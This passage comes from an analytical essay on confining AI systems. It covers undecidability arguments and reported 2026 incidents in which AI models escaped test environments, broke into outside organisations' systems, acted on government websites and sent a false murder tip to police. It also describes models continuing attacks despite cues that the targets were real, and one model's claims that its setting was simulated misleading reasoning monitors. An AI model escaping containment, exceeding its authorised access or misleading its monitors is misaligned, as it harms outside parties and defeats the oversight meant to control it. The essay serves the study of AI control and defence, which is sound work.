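Confinement also doesn't always require predicting what the agent will compute. The proof assumes that the program has an instruction that harms people, and engineers remove one such instruction when they leave out the network link to the breakers. The objection that a superintelligence with any output at all can harm people by persuading them is Chalmers's argument again, and its strength depends on how capable the system is.

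Real computers also have finite memory, unlike the ones in the proof. A closed machine with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states, so if it hasn't stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it is repeating itself and will never stop. This makes the question decidable in principle, but it helps very little in practice, since 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The size of modern AI systems is a more serious obstacle to predicting them than undecidability is.

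The proof gives no advantage to internal restrictions. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "harms people" or "never deceives its users". So no general procedure can examine an arbitrary design and decide whether the system will behave well. Developers could avoid the problem by building only restricted kinds of program that people know how to check, as engineers do for train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues think such programs could never deal with epidemics or poverty. If they are right, anyone who wants certainty has to give up those uses, whether they are checking a system's design or guarding what it does.

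### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems far short of superintelligence began to reach computer systems and websites that their operators had not meant them to reach. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and the company added a fourth incident in September. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police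 tip*, Anthropic disclosed milder cases on 9 October in which Claude had acted in unintended ways on outside websites, some belonging to American government agencies. OpenAI's agents had also had unintended contact with American agencies, including the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian news report.

In the July and August cases, OpenAI's barrier was the only closed one that the models overcame, and they did so through a weakness the company's engineers hadn't known about. In all four of Anthropic's security-test incidents, the company had told the model that it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left a connection open. The British institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)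 points out, so there was no barrier to the internet to overcome. The models didn't have to persuade anyone to open anything in the Hugging Face case or in Anthropic's four.

Most of this record therefore shows how often people set up restrictions improperly. It provides less evidence about how well a sound restriction withstands a capable system. Both kinds of failure raise e in the earlier risk formula, the chance that a system gets access nobody granted, but they need different remedies. An engineer can find an open connection by testing for it before each run, but can't test for a weakness that nobody has thought of. The Hugging Face case is the strongest evidence for the objection because it shows that models in 2026 could already escape an environment that their developer had deliberately sealed.

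All four of Anthropic's security-test incidents happened in tests it runs before releasing a model, and the Hugging Face attack also began in a test. A rule that only limited public release would have prevented none of them. It might even have left outsiders with less protection than customers have, because Anthropic runs these tests without the filters it adds to its public models, to measure what the model itself can do. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. The models in the October cases included Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale, but those cases also arose in Anthropic's own tests and internal use.

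The developers took anywhere from days to months to notice the incidents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI realised on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic took longer. The earliest of its first three incidents dated from April, and it found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while collecting records for an outside review by METR.

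In one of the October cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic told the police in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable", The Business Times reports. The tip did little damage because a filter classed it as spam and investigators never saw it, according to *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a report from the Japanese technology site ITmedia.

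The companies found many of these cases only by searching old records, so the true number may be higher. The known incidents were also very rare. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who watched 3,000 runs would have an 88% chance of seeing no unauthorised access. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It later searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, which suggests that the worst cases are few, at least among those its search could recognise.

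### What the models did after the barrier failed

Once a model reaches the open internet, the harm it does depends largely on its disposition. Anthropic's incidents are useful evidence about this because several models ended up in similar situations.

An internal research model stopped its attack, without being told to, when it realised that its target was real. This is the clearest case of a model's disposition limiting the damage after an external restriction had failed. It may have been luck, however, because the model usually carried on attacking when Anthropic re-ran it from various points in the episode.

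Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to proceed. Mythos 5 was more worrying because it kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, and stronger evidence to the contrary had little effect on its actions until Anthropic made the evidence unmistakable.

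In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely. But if the model would have stopped given the chance, then it had a useful disposition that the test's design kept it from acting on, and adding a way to stop and report a problem would have been an easy remedy.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told they were offline and seemed to believe it. In September, after learning more, it withdrew that reading and said it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. That is misalignment by the definition used here, but not the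 kind Chalmers worried about. He described a confined system whose goal is to escape, whereas Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise treats the cases as a problem of how laboratories secure their tests.

Anthropic also tested new AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled them too. Chalmers warned that observing a system gives it a way to influence the observer. As far as anyone can tell, Mythos 5 influenced its monitor without trying to. Monitors that could block an action as it happened, however, reliably caught these behaviours in Anthropic's tests.

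In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so nobody knows how they would act in a real one.

### How quickly each remedy worked

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records in its review. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused some of its work on models.

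By 31 August, less than six weeks later, Anthropic had resumed its security tests under new external restrictions. It conceded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. The environment now has no internet connection by default, and someone verifies this before every test. A program monitors for escape attempts, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers must also check that each exercise has a solution, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for one outside the test environment. The instructions now tell the model not to use the internet, rather than assuring it that it has no connection, which may turn out to be false.

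Work on the models' dispositions had started earlier and was unfinished. Anthropic suspects that part of the problem comes from flawed training tasks, which reward a model for cheating or can't be solved honestly. In April it paused other changes to its training tasks for about a month while it overhauled them, and it flagged more than 10% for repair. It later tested its suspicion by training a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that careful training prevents some escapes, but in September the company still could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour.

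The external remedy took weeks, while the internal one took months. Anthropic could check much of the external remedy directly by testing whether a connection was closed, but it can't yet tell how well the internal remedy works outside a simulation.

However, the quick remedy covered only the places where Anthropic had looked. Its review had concentrated on security tests that were supposed to be offline. When it extended the review to tests that use real websites and to everyday use inside the company, it found the cases it disclosed in October. According to ITmedia, it then decided to cut off the internet in all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work. In *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Ghaffary describes a narrower measure that restricts some types of internet access during testing. She also reports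 that the American government now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents, which should at least help victims find out sooner.

Cutting the internet connection is fast because it blocks all access at once, including access that developers and customers need. A developer can't learn how a model behaves on real websites without letting it use some, and customers who buy a browsing agent want it to browse. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic plans to work with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task. The outcome then depends on the monitors and the model's own disposition. Similarly, the electricity company can permanently keep its customer service agent away from the breakers, but the agent still has to deal with customers to do its job.
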